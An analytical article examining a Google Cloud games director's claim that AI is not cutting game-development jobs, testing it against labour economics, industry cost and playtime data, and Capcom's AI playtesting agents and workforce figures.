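# Is AI taking game-development jobs? The Google Cloud games chief's denial and the evidence

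## What Jack Buser said, and what he was answering

On 24 August 2026, Jack Buser, global director for games at Google Cloud, told game developers at the gamescom dev conference in Cologne that he had not seen a game company adopt AI to get rid of a team. Google Cloud rents computing power and AI models to other businesses, and Buser's job is to interest game studios in them.

Neil Long covered the talk the next day in Mobilegamer.biz's *Google says survival sim Colony, from blockchain studio Parallel* (2026). Long reported that Buser had "yet to find a game company say" that it would bring in AI "to get rid of this team". "That just doesn't happen," Buser said, but then qualified this, adding, "I mean, it must happen out there somewhere." Much of the rest was promotion, including praise for Colony, a survival game with AI at its centre that Google was showing on its stand.

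Many game developers, and some people who write about games, fear or believe the opposite. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) summarises earlier research in which developers worried that generative AI, which produces text, code, images, sound or 3D models on request, would displace them. They also described adopting it as urgent and inevitable. In *Is This All You Can Conjure* (2026), a hostile reply to one of Buser's blog posts, Plunkett wrote that managers and owners are usually the ones pushing AI on their workers, though he also doubted that it speeds up development much.

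A week after the talk, Buser went further in an interview with Kyle Barr for Gizmodo's *Meet the Google Exec Trying to Convince a Skeptical Gaming Industry*. Barr asked how he pitches AI so that a developer can keep the same number of people and still pay Google for its models. Buser compared AI to an Iron Man suit, which does very little without a human inside. He said he could not think of "a single example of where a team size has gotten smaller" and had repeatedly seen AI "bolted on to the existing team".

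### Intent, team size and employment

The two remarks are about different things, and neither is about how many people the industry employs. Arguments over AI and game jobs tend to run three claims together:

- The claim about intent: no game company adopts AI with the stated aim of removing a team.
- The claim about team size: teams that adopt AI do not get smaller.
- The claim about employment: AI does not reduce the number of jobs in game development as a whole, including contractors and new hires.

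Any of these can be false while another is true. Suppose a studio buys AI to test its games faster, not to remove a team. It keeps all its testers but drops the outside firm that used to help, so there are fewer jobs overall.

Buser's remarks in Cologne were about intent, and they support a weaker claim than the one above. He said no company had told him of such an aim, but he guessed that some company somewhere has one. That amounts to conceding that the general claim is probably false. At most, his remarks show that the practice is rare enough, or quiet enough, that he had not come across it.

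His remark to Gizmodo is about team size. It is the bolder of the two because it is about what happened to teams, regardless of what anyone intended, and a studio's staff numbers could in principle confirm or refute it. In the spring he had said something similar about Capcom, the Japanese publisher of Street Fighter and Resident Evil, which uses a Google-based system of AI agents to playtest its games. In Capacity's *Why telcos can’t afford to ignore what’s happening in gaming right now* (2026), Buser said "they've still got all the people". He told Gizmodo that Capcom's development team was "the exact same size". Capcom is the only studio whose team size he mentions in either interview, so his general statement rests on his memory of cases he does not name. It also depends on what counts as a team, since a studio can truthfully report an unchanged development team after cutting back on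 freelancers or on testers employed by someone else.

Buser comes closest to addressing employment in an April interview with GamesIndustry.biz, which Andy Chalk quotes in PC Gamer's *Google executive responsible for AI has a solution*. He said that for someone in a studio who fears for their job, the pressure comes from the state of the industry and is "outside of anything to do with AI". He explains that pressure the same way from interview to interview. He says the cost of making a new game has nearly doubled since 2017, and more than half of all playing time goes to games over six years old, so a new title competes for the remainder. He told Capacity that players spent nearly $200 billion in 2025, yet operating profits have fallen by about 7% a year on average since 2021.

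Even if all of that is right, AI could still be eliminating jobs. Buser is explaining why studios were in trouble to begin with. If anything, a studio short of money has more reason than a comfortable one to use AI to cut its wage bill.

Buser had said that AI would help "right-size these business models", and Chalk pointed out that "right-size" is a euphemism for laying people off. Chalk seems to read too much into the word, since Buser was talking about business models and went on to speak of a healthier industry for small and large companies. But Buser did not say that a right-sized business would employ as many people.

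The summary line accompanying Long's Mobilegamer.biz article on the talk is another source of confusion. In it, Buser counters claims that AI is taking people's jobs, "citing Capcom, Plarium, Nexon and Square Enix as examples", which suggests that these four companies adopted AI without cutting jobs. The article itself lists them as partners that use Google's AI: Capcom for debugging, Plarium for crunching data, Nexon for moderating chat, and Square Enix for non-player characters (NPCs), the characters in a game that the software controls. Long does not report Buser saying anything about staffing at any of them, so the list is evidence of what large game companies buy from Google, not of what happened to their employees.

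### The seller as a witness

Buser has spent most of his career persuading game companies to adopt new technology. In March 2002, Game Developer (2002) reported that Dolby Laboratories, the audio company, had promoted him from "evangelist" to manager of relations with game developers. He then spent nearly a decade at PlayStation, according to his biography for the 2026 GDC Festival of Gaming, an annual industry conference. There he worked on the virtual world PlayStation Home and the subscription services PlayStation Plus and PlayStation Now. He was the tenth person to join Stadia, Google's game-streaming service, according to Liao in *Google Never Left Video Games*, and he stayed for five years. In September 2021, the year before Google decided to shut Stadia down, he moved to Google Cloud, as reported in Game World Observer's *Google refocuses its gaming strategy with Jack Buser’s transition*.

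Reporters often describe Buser as Google Cloud's games boss, which may overstate his seniority. Informa (2026), the conference's organiser, listed Catherine Hawayek as "Head of Google Cloud for Games" and Buser as a director.

Buser concluded from Stadia that Google should supply game companies. "So rather than try to compete with them, enable them," he told Liao. Google has not kept strictly to that. In October 2026 it launched Playground, an experimental platform that uses AI to make games for its users (Moon, 2026, *Google's experimental Playground platform uses AI to create games for you*). Google now has a stake in AI-made games as well as in selling AI to human developers.

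Google Cloud used to sell studios mostly servers for online games, databases that hold players' progress, and tools for analysing how people play. It now also advertises AI models for every step from early design to code generation and testing, along with AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps. Most of this runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In *A new era of gaming*, a sales text from March, Buser (2026) offers studios relief from rising costs by automating "repetitive tasks like playtesting and code generation". His examples come from companies that build on Google's models. He writes that a tool from Dreamlands lets studios prototype ideas that once took months and $100,000 for a fraction of the price. He also cites a plugin from Élisa Interactive, for people who build games on Roblox, that cuts a typical scene-building task from 17 minutes to under 20 seconds.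 These are sellers' figures, and they measure human work that studios no longer have to pay for.

Buser therefore has two audiences. An executive who signs a contract with Google wants to spend less on each task, and the artists listening in Cologne wanted to hear that they would keep their jobs. Barr's question to him raised the difficulty. A studio that keeps everyone and also pays Google spends more each month, so it has to recover the money by finishing sooner or selling more. Barr cites Luke Dicken, former head of AI at the publisher Take-Two, who says nobody yet knows whether paying for these models makes a marked difference to development time, cost or sales. Buser told Gizmodo he hoped that games might again cost tens of millions of dollars instead of hundreds, and that a publisher could then take three or four chances where it now takes one. If that happened, the same people would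 have more games to make.

Buser is still a useful witness because he sees a great many studios. In an interview for Mobilegamer.biz's *What players don't realise is that their favourite games right now*, he said that all ten of the largest game companies by revenue are Google Cloud customers "to some degree", which would include a company that rents only servers. His staff go through a studio's workflow step by step to find where it slows down. They would learn which jobs take longest, how many hours a tool saves, and whether it works well enough for the customer to keep paying. If large studios regularly bought AI with the declared purpose of dissolving a team, someone in Buser's position would probably have heard about it.

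He is much less likely to hear about the rest. A customer has no need to tell its supplier that it is leaving a vacancy unfilled or letting a testing contract lapse, and it has good reason to keep a planned layoff quiet. In a 2025 Google survey, roughly nine in ten developers said they use AI, Buser told Mobilegamer.biz. Other organisations' surveys find 40 to 50%, and he attributes the gap to how willing developers are to admit it. If they hide their use of AI from people running surveys, they are unlikely to tell someone who gives conference talks that they used it to cut staff.

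Timing is also a problem. Buser told Capacity in April that the work he was watching would not reach the market for another year or two. Many of the teams he has in mind are therefore still mid-project, and their employers have not yet decided how many people the next project needs.

### How a game is made, and by whom

Whether a team has "gotten smaller" also depends on when one counts, because the number of people working on a game rises and falls during development. SMU's *How video games are made* (2024) describes a typical pre-production stage, in which a small group, perhaps a producer, a few programmers and a concept artist, defines the game, writes a design document and builds a rough prototype to test whether the idea is fun. This takes between a week and a year, and many ideas go no further. Buser said in Cologne that studios use AI at this stage "almost universally".

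Production involves the whole team, with writers finalizing the story, artists modeling and animating characters and places, designers laying out the levels, and programmers writing the code. SMU says this stage takes one to four years. Buser cites five, seven or even ten years for the biggest titles. He treats cost as rising in line with time, so he sees long schedules as the root cause of the industry's trouble.

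Testing, known in the industry as quality assurance (QA), goes on throughout development, increases once the game is playable from start to finish, and continues after release. Part of it is playtesting, which means playing through the game to find faults or judge how it plays. According to ScreenSkills' *Games industry career map*, a tester checks particular parts of a game, writes a detailed report on each fault and tests again after the developers have fixed it.

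After release, a game enters live operation, when some of the staff fix faults and make new material while others move to the next project. For an online game this can last for years, and it involves people who never touch the code, such as community managers, data analysts and marketers. Buser has described AI replacing work at this stage too. He told Mobilegamer.biz that his clients feed a guide to their brand into Google's tools and get back the images for their next season or promotion "without endless art reviews and countless people sitting there". He was describing a task that now needs fewer people, though those no longer needed for it may have gone on to better work.

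The United Kingdom has the largest games industry in Europe. Creative PEC's *Creative Industries Skills Audits* (2026) counted 45,240 jobs there in 2024, about twice as many as ten years earlier. About 14% of the workers are self-employed and could lose work without appearing in any studio's layoff figures. Testers are near the bottom of the pay scale. ScreenSkills puts their average pay at £25,000, compared with just over £38,000 across the industry. It lists testing as an entry-level job from which people may train for design or development. Playtesting is also among the first tasks that Buser offers to automate in his sales text.

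## How AI could cut jobs, or keep them, without any team being dismissed

A studio that automates part of its playtesting may end up with fewer testers, the same number or more, depending on what it does with the hours it saves. The usual starting point for analysing this is *Automation and New Tasks*, by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019). It treats production as a collection of tasks that either people or machines perform.

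In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over some tasks and each unit of output needs less labour. It also has an output effect. Automation makes production cheaper, and a firm that sells more as a result needs more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. A game studio may create this extra work by spending its savings on a second title or a bigger world. Finally, new tasks can appear in which people have the advantage, such as setting goals for AI testers and sorting through the faults they report, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

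These forces may not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slow US employment growth in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The longer record is more encouraging, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

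New work also tends to arrive late, and often at a different firm. Esposito and Zhang model an economy in which AI speeds up existing work straight away, while new products take time to develop and find customers. In their model, a sudden gain in efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. New products may not create paid jobs at first either, because founders often do the early work themselves. For example, two people might release a game built with AI before they put anyone on a payroll.

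Their model covers a whole economy, so it makes AI look less harmful to employment than a model of one industry would. If a game tester retrains as a nurse, that person still has a job, even though game development has one fewer.

### A studio with 100 testers

Suppose a studio employs 100 testers and software takes over a share *s* of the testing hours. Let *V* be the volume of testing relative to before. As a fraction of the original hours, the studio still needs

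(1 − *s*) × *V*

hours of human work. Take *s* = 0.7, the share of testing that Square Enix aims to automate. If the volume stays the same (*V* = 1), there is work for 30 testers. To keep all 100, the studio must do about 3.3 times as much testing as before, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3. The required volume climbs steeply as software improves: it is double the old volume at *s* = 0.5 and ten times the old volume at *s* = 0.9.

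This leaves out the time people spend checking the software's output, which Esposito and Zhang include in their model. If each automated hour still needs *v* hours of human review and correction, the human hours per unit of testing are 1 − (1 − *v*) × *s*. With *v* = 0.2, the studio needs 44 testers instead of 30, and it would need about 2.3 times the old volume of testing to keep all 100 busy. In the same model, a firm hands a task to AI only when computing and review together cost less than paying a person, so *s* depends on what Google charges and what its software can do.

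The simple formula also assumes that people will do the same share of any extra testing, but software may take a larger share. It can run a character into walls all night, which no studio would have paid people to do on that scale. If all the added testing is of this kind, *s* rises along with *V* and the studio still needs only 30 testers, however much it tests.

New tasks would add hours. Buser told Gizmodo, for example, that if AI is trying to break the game's geometry, a tester can consider whether a sword on level three is more powerful than intended in the design document. That sounds like better work, but if volume stayed the same, the studio would have to find enough of it to fill 70 full-time jobs and be willing to pay for them.

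### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

A studio that needs fewer testers can shrink its team without dismissing anyone. If 15% of its testers leave each year and it replaces none of them, a team of 100 falls to about 61 in three years, less time than a big game takes to make. The table lists this and other ways in which jobs can disappear, with the data that would reveal each.

| How the job goes | What the studio does | Data that would reveal it |
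|---|---|---|
| Unfilled vacancy | Closes the post when someone leaves | Headcount by department over several years; number of job adverts |
| Fewer junior hires | Keeps its experienced staff and recruits fewer beginners | New hires by age and experience; entry-level share of adverts |
| Ended outside contract | Lets an agreement with a QA or art firm lapse | Spending on outsourcing; the outside firm's headcount; game credits |
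| Voluntary exit | Offers payoffs, or changes the work until people resign | Resignations and buyouts, and how many of those people it replaces |
| Cut to pay for AI | Trims jobs elsewhere to fund software and computing | AI spending and payroll in the accounts; internal budgets |

Layoff records include few of these losses. They do include many cuts made to pay for AI, but the people affected may do work that AI hasn't touched, in which case the company can truthfully say that software did not replace them. Every row of the table could be consistent with Buser's claim about intent.

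Outsourcing took a record 35.5% of spending on game content in 2025, up from 30.6% in 2017, according to *The State of Video Gaming in 2026* (Ball, 2026), an annual review by the investor and analyst Matthew Ball. The recent growth has come mostly from art, design and engineering, not testing. In one of Ball's examples, the studio Team Cherry credited three of its own people and 94 outsiders on a game. Employment on a game like that could change a great deal while the studio's own team stayed the same size.

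Outsourcing can also lead people to blame AI for job losses it didn't cause. A studio's art department may shrink because its work went to a cheaper firm abroad, and Ball finds that job openings are increasingly concentrated in lower-cost countries. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need combined job figures for the studio and its contractors from before and after the studio adopted AI, and ideally the same figures for similar studios that didn't adopt it.

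### Buser's argument from costs and playtime

Buser acknowledges that the industry has lost jobs. He told GamesIndustry.biz that this happened "because the business of video games is broken" (quoted by Palumbo in *Google Cloud’s Jack Buser*), and he offers AI as a way to fix it.

Buser says that publishers spend about 90% more on a new game than in 2017, profits have fallen, and old games take up more than half of players' time. One failure can put the team in deep trouble. He ties cost to development time, so he expects faster development to make games cheaper. He told Capacity that AI could cut development cycles from five to ten years to two or three. A publisher could then make three or four games in place of one, he argues, which would let it take more risks and survive a flop, as big publishers did in the PlayStation 2 era of the early 2000s.

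Buser credits his playtime figure to Newzoo, a market research firm. In Newzoo's *PC & Console Gaming Report 2026* (2026), games at least six years old took 54% of hours played in 2025. The data cover PC, PlayStation and Xbox in 37 countries, but not phones, China or India. Buser's phrase to Gizmodo, "the vast majority of playtime globally", therefore overstated both the share and the coverage. He was closer in *Ready player infinity* (2025), where he wrote "more than half". Newzoo's figure also jumped from 39% in 2022 to 53% in 2023. Part of that jump probably came from Fortnite, released in 2017, turning six, which would raise the figure even if players' habits stayed the same.

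Buser gives no source for the 90% rise in costs. The closest match is in Boston Consulting Group's *The Gaming Report* (2024). It found that budgets for AAA games, the most expensive class of PC and console games, grew 6% a year from 2017 to 2022, and it forecast growth of 8% a year from then until 2028. Compounded from 2017, those rates give an increase of 82% by 2026 and 97% by 2027. If Buser's number comes from this report, it is partly a forecast and does not cover cheaper games.

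The profit figure probably comes from Ball, whose review appeared the month before Buser quoted the number to Capacity. Ball adds up the operating income of 33 publishers, excluding Chinese companies and those owned by gaming platforms. Their profits were lower in 2025 than in 2019, although players' spending worldwide had grown by more than 40%. A fall of 7% a year from 2021 to 2025 would leave profits about a quarter lower, which is a serious decline but one limited to this group of companies.

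Buser's Iron Man comparison is meant to show that a studio using AI still needs its people. "It's still you inside the suit of armor," he said in January, according to eWeek's *Google Cloud’s Gaming Chief Thinks AI Is the Iron Man Suit* (2026). That may well be true of current tools, and it would mean a studio can't do without people entirely, but it doesn't establish how many people a studio needs. In the tester example, when *s* = 0.7, the studio still has testers, but 30 instead of 100.

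### Whether enough new games can find players

If a team of 200 takes five years to make a game, the game requires 1,000 person-years of work. If AI halved the time, it would require 500. The team would be the same size as before, and Buser could cite it as another example of AI "bolted on to the existing team". But all 200 would keep their jobs only if the publisher had another game for them to start.

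Employment holds steady only if studios make enough extra games to offset the fall in labour per game. Making three or four games in place of one might be enough, depending on how cheap they become. If the cost of a $200 million game falls to $50 million, four games would cost as much as one did before. But Buser talks of going from hundreds of millions to "tens of millions", and four games at $30 million each would cost only $120 million. Some of that would pay for AI models, leaving even less for wages.

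The extra games would also need players. Newzoo reports that total playtime was flat in 2025 and that the year's new releases accounted for 13% of it. Ball puts the share at 4 to 7% when he leaves out annual editions, such as yearly football games, and about half of that goes to a handful of titles. If the number of new releases tripled while their combined share stayed the same, the average new game would get a third of the playtime it gets now. In its *Video Gaming Report 2026*, BCG expects AI to cut costs and development time but warns that it offers "no shortcuts to customer acquisition", which could get harder if quickly made games flood the market.

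The market is already crowded, and many more games do not necessarily mean many more jobs. According to Ball, the number of games released each year rose 150% on PC and 330% on console between 2019 and 2025. His figures for spending on game development, which include mobile games, imply growth of about 47% over the same period, with more than four-fifths of the increase coming by 2022.

Buser's playtime figure makes the prospects for new games look worse than they are, because players spend money and time differently. Someone may play Fortnite every evening for free and still buy a new game every few months. Newzoo found that new PC games outside the annual series took 10% of playtime but 30% of revenue in 2025, although the revenue figure covers only the United States and five European countries. PC games outside the top 20 increased their share of playtime from 33% in 2022 to 42% in 2025,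 and their share of revenue from 48% to 56%. Growth in sales of paid games came mainly from those priced under $50. These figures are the best evidence that players would buy the smaller, cheaper games Buser has in mind, at least on PC.

Even so, players will spend only so much on games. Newzoo forecasts that PC and console revenue will grow 17%, from $88.3 billion in 2025 to $103.7 billion in 2028. That could support three times as many games only if each one earned and cost far less than games do today. Publishers also want their profits back, which is the point of Buser's pitch to them. Unless sales rise enough, publishers would have to cut spending to restore those profits, and much of a studio's spending is on wages.

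Recent behaviour suggests that publishers do not automatically turn extra revenue into extra work. Ball reports that in 2025 spending on game content was at its lowest share of revenue in seven years, excluding the pandemic. Publishers might put AI savings into bigger games instead of more games. Nearly all the publishers BCG spoke to in 2024 expected budgets to keep rising. Making bigger games would protect jobs, but the publisher would again depend on the success of a single title.

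### Studios that might otherwise close

Buser's best reply is that this argument compares a studio that uses AI with one that carries on as before, and many studios can't carry on as before. In January he warned that studios that refuse AI might not survive, eWeek reported. If a studio closes, its artists and programmers lose their jobs along with its testers.

A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose the studio with 100 testers has 500 employees, and AI eliminates 70 testing jobs. If AI also removed any risk of closure, 430 people would keep their jobs. Without AI, the expected number of jobs is 500 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the studio closes. AI therefore saves more jobs than it eliminates, on average, if *p* is above 14%. If AI only halves the risk, *p* has to be above about 25%. Either level of risk is plausible for a studio with one expensive game in development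 and no other income.

There is also good evidence that studios are in trouble. Private funding for game makers fell by another 55% in 2025, by Ball's count, and large publishers cancelled more projects. *Squeezed in the Middle*, by the consultancy Bain, describes large studios facing rising costs and more competitors, with new PC and console releases up about 30% a year over a decade.

Nobody has established how much AI lowers *p*. High costs are only part of the problem. Spending on games in eight large mature markets, including the United States and Japan, has fallen 4.5% since 2021, and Chinese publishers have captured about half of the world's growth since 2019. Cheaper development would help a studio cope with lower sales, but it wouldn't bring back lost customers.

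AI would help the studio's competitors as well. Buser told GamesIndustry.biz that AI lets smaller companies compete with games that have larger budgets. But in a market where total playtime is flat, a new game mostly has to take its players from other games, so some of the jobs that AI saves at one studio may be lost at another.

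## How Capcom's AI playtesters work, and what they did to human work

Capcom is Buser's main example. On 23 July 2026, Capcom engineers Naohiro Nomura, Ryota Sakiyama and Yudai Hirata gave a talk at CEDEC, a Japanese conference for game developers, about the AI agents they had built to playtest Monster Hunter Stories 3, a role-playing game in which the player raises monsters and fights alongside them. Inven Global's *Capcom's Quest for Efficient AI-Driven Testing* (2026) covers the talk step by step.

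### Why release builds needed human testers

Studios automated some of their testing years before generative AI, but the usual methods need a development build, an internal version of the game. A development build records the character's position, the current scene and progress through the story, and it has built-in error checks. A test program can read all this without analyzing the image on screen.

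Programmers remove that data from the release build, the version customers buy, to make the game more secure and efficient. That leaves little for a conventional test program to read, so people had to check release builds by playing them. Nomura said the amount to check kept growing because games now have more detailed graphics, more complex physics and more online features.

Capcom wanted an agent that could play a release build from the opening to the ending, day and night, using only the picture on the screen and a virtual controller or keyboard. Capcom had needed people to do this job, so the engineers were automating human work, regardless of what the company then did with those people.

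### From the screen to the controller

The software first works out what is on the screen, using four methods:

- Text recognition extracts words, such as the contents of a message window or the name of a selected weapon.
- Template matching searches the picture for a known image, such as a menu icon, and finds its exact position.
- Colour detection checks an area of the screen very quickly. If the whole screen is black, the game is loading, and a certain green means that a menu is open.
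- A vision-language model, a type of generative AI that takes an image and a written prompt, handles scenes that are hard to define in advance, such as the startup logos and the title screen.

Only the vision-language model is generative AI. The other three methods are much older and do a large part of the work.

Most of the agent's actions then follow rules the engineers wrote, such as "if the screen shows A, do B". The engineers preferred rules because they could trace why the agent had done something and correct that behaviour without affecting the rest, which helps when a game's specifications change daily.

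Sakiyama's example was fast travel, which moves the character straight to a chosen place. The agent opens the menu, and text recognition looks for the words "Please select a destination". Colour detection finds the teal cursor, and text recognition reads the destination's name. The agent confirms the destination and chooses a time of day. When the text disappears and the screen goes black, the system counts the step as complete.

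The engineers broke the whole story into steps, such as talking to one character or fighting one boss, and reused the same modules for conversations, menus and movement. Walking through a 3D world took more preparation. They ran the routes automatically in the development build and saved pictures of each one, with notes on jumps and camera angles. In towns, the agent compares the live picture with the saved one, estimates how far off course it is and adjusts the controller's sticks. In open country, it compares patterns on the mini-map instead.

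An agent can also get stuck, perhaps in scenery or a frozen conversation. It tries fast travel first, then restarts the game and loads an earlier save. If neither works, it marks that section as impossible to clear and continues from a save file the team prepared from a later point in the game. The run can then reach the ending, but somebody still has to find out what went wrong in the skipped section.

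### How the agents fight

Fixed rules were not enough for combat, because attacks in Monster Hunter Stories 3 beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors and the outcome also depends on elements, status effects and the player's monsters. The system combines what it reads on the screen into one description of the battle and lists the moves available that turn. It also looks up the enemy's weaknesses and tricks in a database that the team compiled from the game's specifications. Three language models use this information, the previous turns and any instructions from staff to predict the best move. If the chance of winning stays low, the agent avoids the fight and trains its characters first.

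Staff can write instructions in ordinary language. If someone asks the agent to fight without healing, the software removes healing potions from the agent's options, so a language model can't select one. A vaguer request, such as playing defensively, goes into the model's prompt. One program can therefore imitate many styles of play, while a human tester would have to play through the game again for each one.

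### Who gets which test, and who reads the results

A central server divides the work among many machines. One might follow the story while another fights and a third explores. Some runs cover the whole game systematically, while others concentrate on trouble spots. A language model identifies these by ranking the monsters and places that appear in the past month's bug tickets.

When the game crashes, the system compares the technical record with those of earlier crashes and files a ticket if the fault is new. At nine each morning it summarizes the night's results. The engineers designed it so that planners and QA staff could ask it questions without writing code, which suggests Capcom still had QA staff. But the system now does some of the work of choosing where to test and writing up faults, which are also parts of a tester's job.

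Other agents at Capcom have a wider range of tasks. Google Cloud's *How Capcom Is Leading the Way for Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026) describes four kinds, all built on Google's platform:

- Visual inspection agents use Gemini to tell a technical fault from a deliberate effect, such as the atmosphere of a horror game.
- Predictive agents use past data to send test bots to the parts of a game most likely to break.
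- Knowledge agents answer new employees' questions about how experienced engineers solved similar problems.
- Data agents find inefficiencies in large datasets and summarise technical logs.

Capcom's playtesting system runs all night and could easily produce more reports than staff can read, so the company uses a second agent to filter them. Shinichi Inoue, Capcom's vice president of engineering, described this agent to the Japanese site 4Gamer. According to the translation in Automaton's *Capcom engineers say even the smartest AI “can’t match our creators”*, it compares each report with the game director's concept before a person reads it. Much of this happens overnight, and staff then receive the cases that are most likely to be wrong for that particular game.

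In the tester formula, the second agent reduces *v*, the human review needed for each automated hour, but not to zero. Video Games Chronicle's *Capcom* (2026) quotes Kazuki Abe, the technical director who leads Capcom's AI work, as saying that people control the instructions and the results, while AI handles the steps between. He also said the goal was to replace the routine tasks that come with creative work.

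### What 30,000 hours a month means

Google Cloud announced in April that Capcom's agents operate for more than 30,000 hours a month. Inven Global gives the same figure from the July talk and calls the work "aging tests", which run a game for long periods to expose faults that build up over time.

The 30,000-hour figure originally measured how long the machines ran, but Capacity and Buser later described it as human work saved. Five days after Google's announcement, Capacity reported that the system was saving 30,000 hours of human labour every month. In August, Buser told Gizmodo that it was adding "an extra 30,000 human hours of toil" that people didn't have to do.

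The difference is large. In a 30-day month, one machine can run for 720 hours, while a full-time employee works about 160:

30,000 ÷ 720 ≈ 42 machines

30,000 ÷ 160 ≈ 188 people

Forty-two machines is a modest number for a company of Capcom's size. The agents cover around half a dozen games (Kell, 2026, *Capcom, Virgin Voyages bet on AI to reshape gaming and cruise travel*), or about seven machines per game. The more dramatic figure of "188 testers" is not a count of jobs replaced.

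Capcom probably never had people doing most of these hours, since much of the total is likely to be additional overnight testing that only software makes affordable. Buser's word "extra" fits that reading, but it also undermines his claim that people were spared toil, because they weren't going to do the additional testing anyway.

An hour of machine play also doesn't equal a fixed amount of human work. The total presumably includes time an agent spends stuck in the scenery, where a person would notice and move on. In other tests, the software may check far more in an hour than a person could. It could therefore have displaced far fewer than 30,000 hours of human work or, in principle, more.

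Some human testing work was surely displaced. People used to check release builds by hand, and Hirata said that AI had relieved the burden of repetitive testing and data collection. Estimating how much was displaced would require comparing the hours people spent testing similar games before and after Capcom introduced the agents, and Inven Global's account of the talk doesn't include that comparison.

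### The equipment check

Capcom's visual inspection agents look for faults that appear when a character changes equipment. Kell reports that this check can take human playtesters 5,280 hours and takes the AI about 72. This is the one comparison Capcom has given between people and software.

The 5,280 hours equal a month's work for 33 people. The AI finishes in 72 hours, which is three days if it runs without a break. Kell doesn't say how many machines run at once or how long people spend reviewing the results, so dividing 5,280 by 72 doesn't show how much labour the software saves.

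It is also unclear whether people ever did the whole check. Kell writes that it "can take" 5,280 hours, which could describe past work or an estimate for a complete check. The figure equals the total hours 30 people would work in 22 eight-hour days, so it may have come from a planning calculation. In the same interview, Abe said that people find it hard to check everything in a current game world because it is "as big as one city", with thousands of characters and tens of thousands of objects.

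If testers used to try every combination, the software displaced up to 5,280 hours of work per check. If they tried only a tenth, it displaced about 528 hours, and the rest is testing the game would not otherwise have had. A partial check seems more likely, because a full one would take 33 person-months for one category of fault, and the studio would have to repeat at least some of it whenever artists changed the characters or their equipment. The loss of human work is therefore probably much smaller than the headline figure, and players get a better-tested game.

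### What happened to Capcom's workforce

Capcom's public statements are mostly about intent. "We are not intending to lower the workforce," Inoue told Kell. At a Capcom conference on 2 October 2026, company representatives said that "AI is not a replacement for humans" (Haddick, 2026, *Here’s What Capcom Said About Using Generative AI In The RE Engine*). Buser went further and said that the development team is the same size, which can be partly checked against Capcom's published staff figures.

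The table combines figures from Capcom's annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2025), and a Capcom results presentation (2026). They count only permanent employees. The total covers the whole group, while the figures for graduates and age cover only the parent company and end in 2025.

| At the end of March | Developers | Graduates hired as developers during the year | Share of developers under 30 |
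|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,285 | 160 | 31.2% |
| 2022 | 2,369 | 139 | 31.9% |
| 2023 | 2,460 | 133 | 31.8% |
| 2024 | 2,675 | 107 | 28.8% |
| 2025 | 2,846 | 126 | 26.9% |
| 2026 | 3,011 | – | – |
| 2027 (plan) | 3,180 | – | – |

Capcom had 32% more developers in March 2026 than five years earlier. If anything, "the exact same size" understates this growth, although these totals don't show how many people worked on any one game.

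Most of this growth came too early to show the agents' effect, since in April 2026 Google described the testing platform as recently launched. Capcom's plan for 2027 is more informative, because the agents were already running for 30,000 hours a month when the company published it in May 2026, and it still expected to add 169 developers within a year. Its managers evidently did not think the system would let them get by with fewer permanent developers, at least in the short term.

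In a slide on generative AI from the same presentation, Capcom lists error checks among the routine tasks that should take up less of the working day, alongside research, drafts and meeting notes. It plans to use the freed time for creative work and new projects. This is the output effect that Buser hopes for across the industry, and Capcom has the sales to fund the extra work.

Capcom is also an unusual test case. Buser presents AI as a rescue for studios whose costs have outgrown their sales, but Capcom has just reported its thirteenth consecutive year of growth in operating profit, with an operating margin of 38.5% in the year to March 2026. It has hired more than 100 developers a year since 2013, and in April 2025 it raised graduates' starting pay to ¥300,000 a month to compete for recruits (Capcom, 2025). A company in this position can automate a lot of work without shrinking its workforce.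 It might have hired even more people without AI, but we can't tell from the totals. A studio with falling sales could install the same system and make a different decision about its testers.

From March 2023 to March 2025, the parent company grew from 2,321 developers to 2,658, but the number under 30 fell from about 738 to about 715. Graduate hiring was also lower than in 2021, although it stayed above Capcom's target of 100 a year and recovered somewhat in 2025. AI testing is an unlikely cause, because these changes came before the platform's launch. But since total headcount can grow while the position of beginners weakens, graduate hiring over the next few years is worth tracking too.

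A Capcom team would shrink slowly if the company simply left vacancies unfilled. Only 2.8% of the parent company's permanent staff left in the year to March 2025. At that rate, a team of 100 would still have about 92 people after three years, even if nobody who left was replaced.

### The testers missing from the count

The biggest gap in the evidence is about people who test Capcom's games but aren't permanent employees. The securities report lists an average of 149 temporary staff in the group's games business during the year to March 2025. That figure includes part-time workers and people on certain fixed contracts, but excludes agency workers, who are employed by another company and sent to Capcom. It would also exclude testers at an outside firm. The workforce tables don't separate testers from other developers, so they don't show how many contracted testers Capcom had before or after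 it began using the agents.

Capcom's developer count would have grown even if the company had ended an outside testing contract, and Inoue's statement about the workforce would still be true if he meant Capcom's own employees. There is no evidence that Capcom ended such a contract.

Capcom could largely settle the matter by publishing what it spends on outside testing for each game. If the credits of successive Monster Hunter Stories games name outside testing firms, comparing them might also give a rough indication, though a longer or more complicated game would need more testers anyway.

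### Ideas for pebbles, and the next engine

Capcom has also used Google's models much earlier in development, to think up objects for its game worlds. Buser told Mobilegamer.biz that the company used Gemini and Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to produce "countless ideas" for things such as pebbles by the roadside. Gemini then picked the ones most likely to interest the art director, who passed a selection to the art team.

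Capcom has told shareholders that it will not put AI-generated assets, such as images and 3D models, in its games. Capcom's experiments with generated ideas in 2025 can fit this policy, because they stopped at the proposal stage and left the finished objects to human artists. Automaton notes that the experiments seem to clash with the policy, and suggests that the company may have changed its mind. The policy protects less work than it may appear to, because people used to sketch the rejected ideas for objects such as pebbles, and a studio can give that task to AI without putting any generated images in the game.

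Inoue explains the policy by saying that even the best AI can't match Capcom's creators in "sensibility", so people's effort is best spent where that quality counts. "That's the current reality," he added. His argument depends on what AI can do now, so it would weaken if the models improved.

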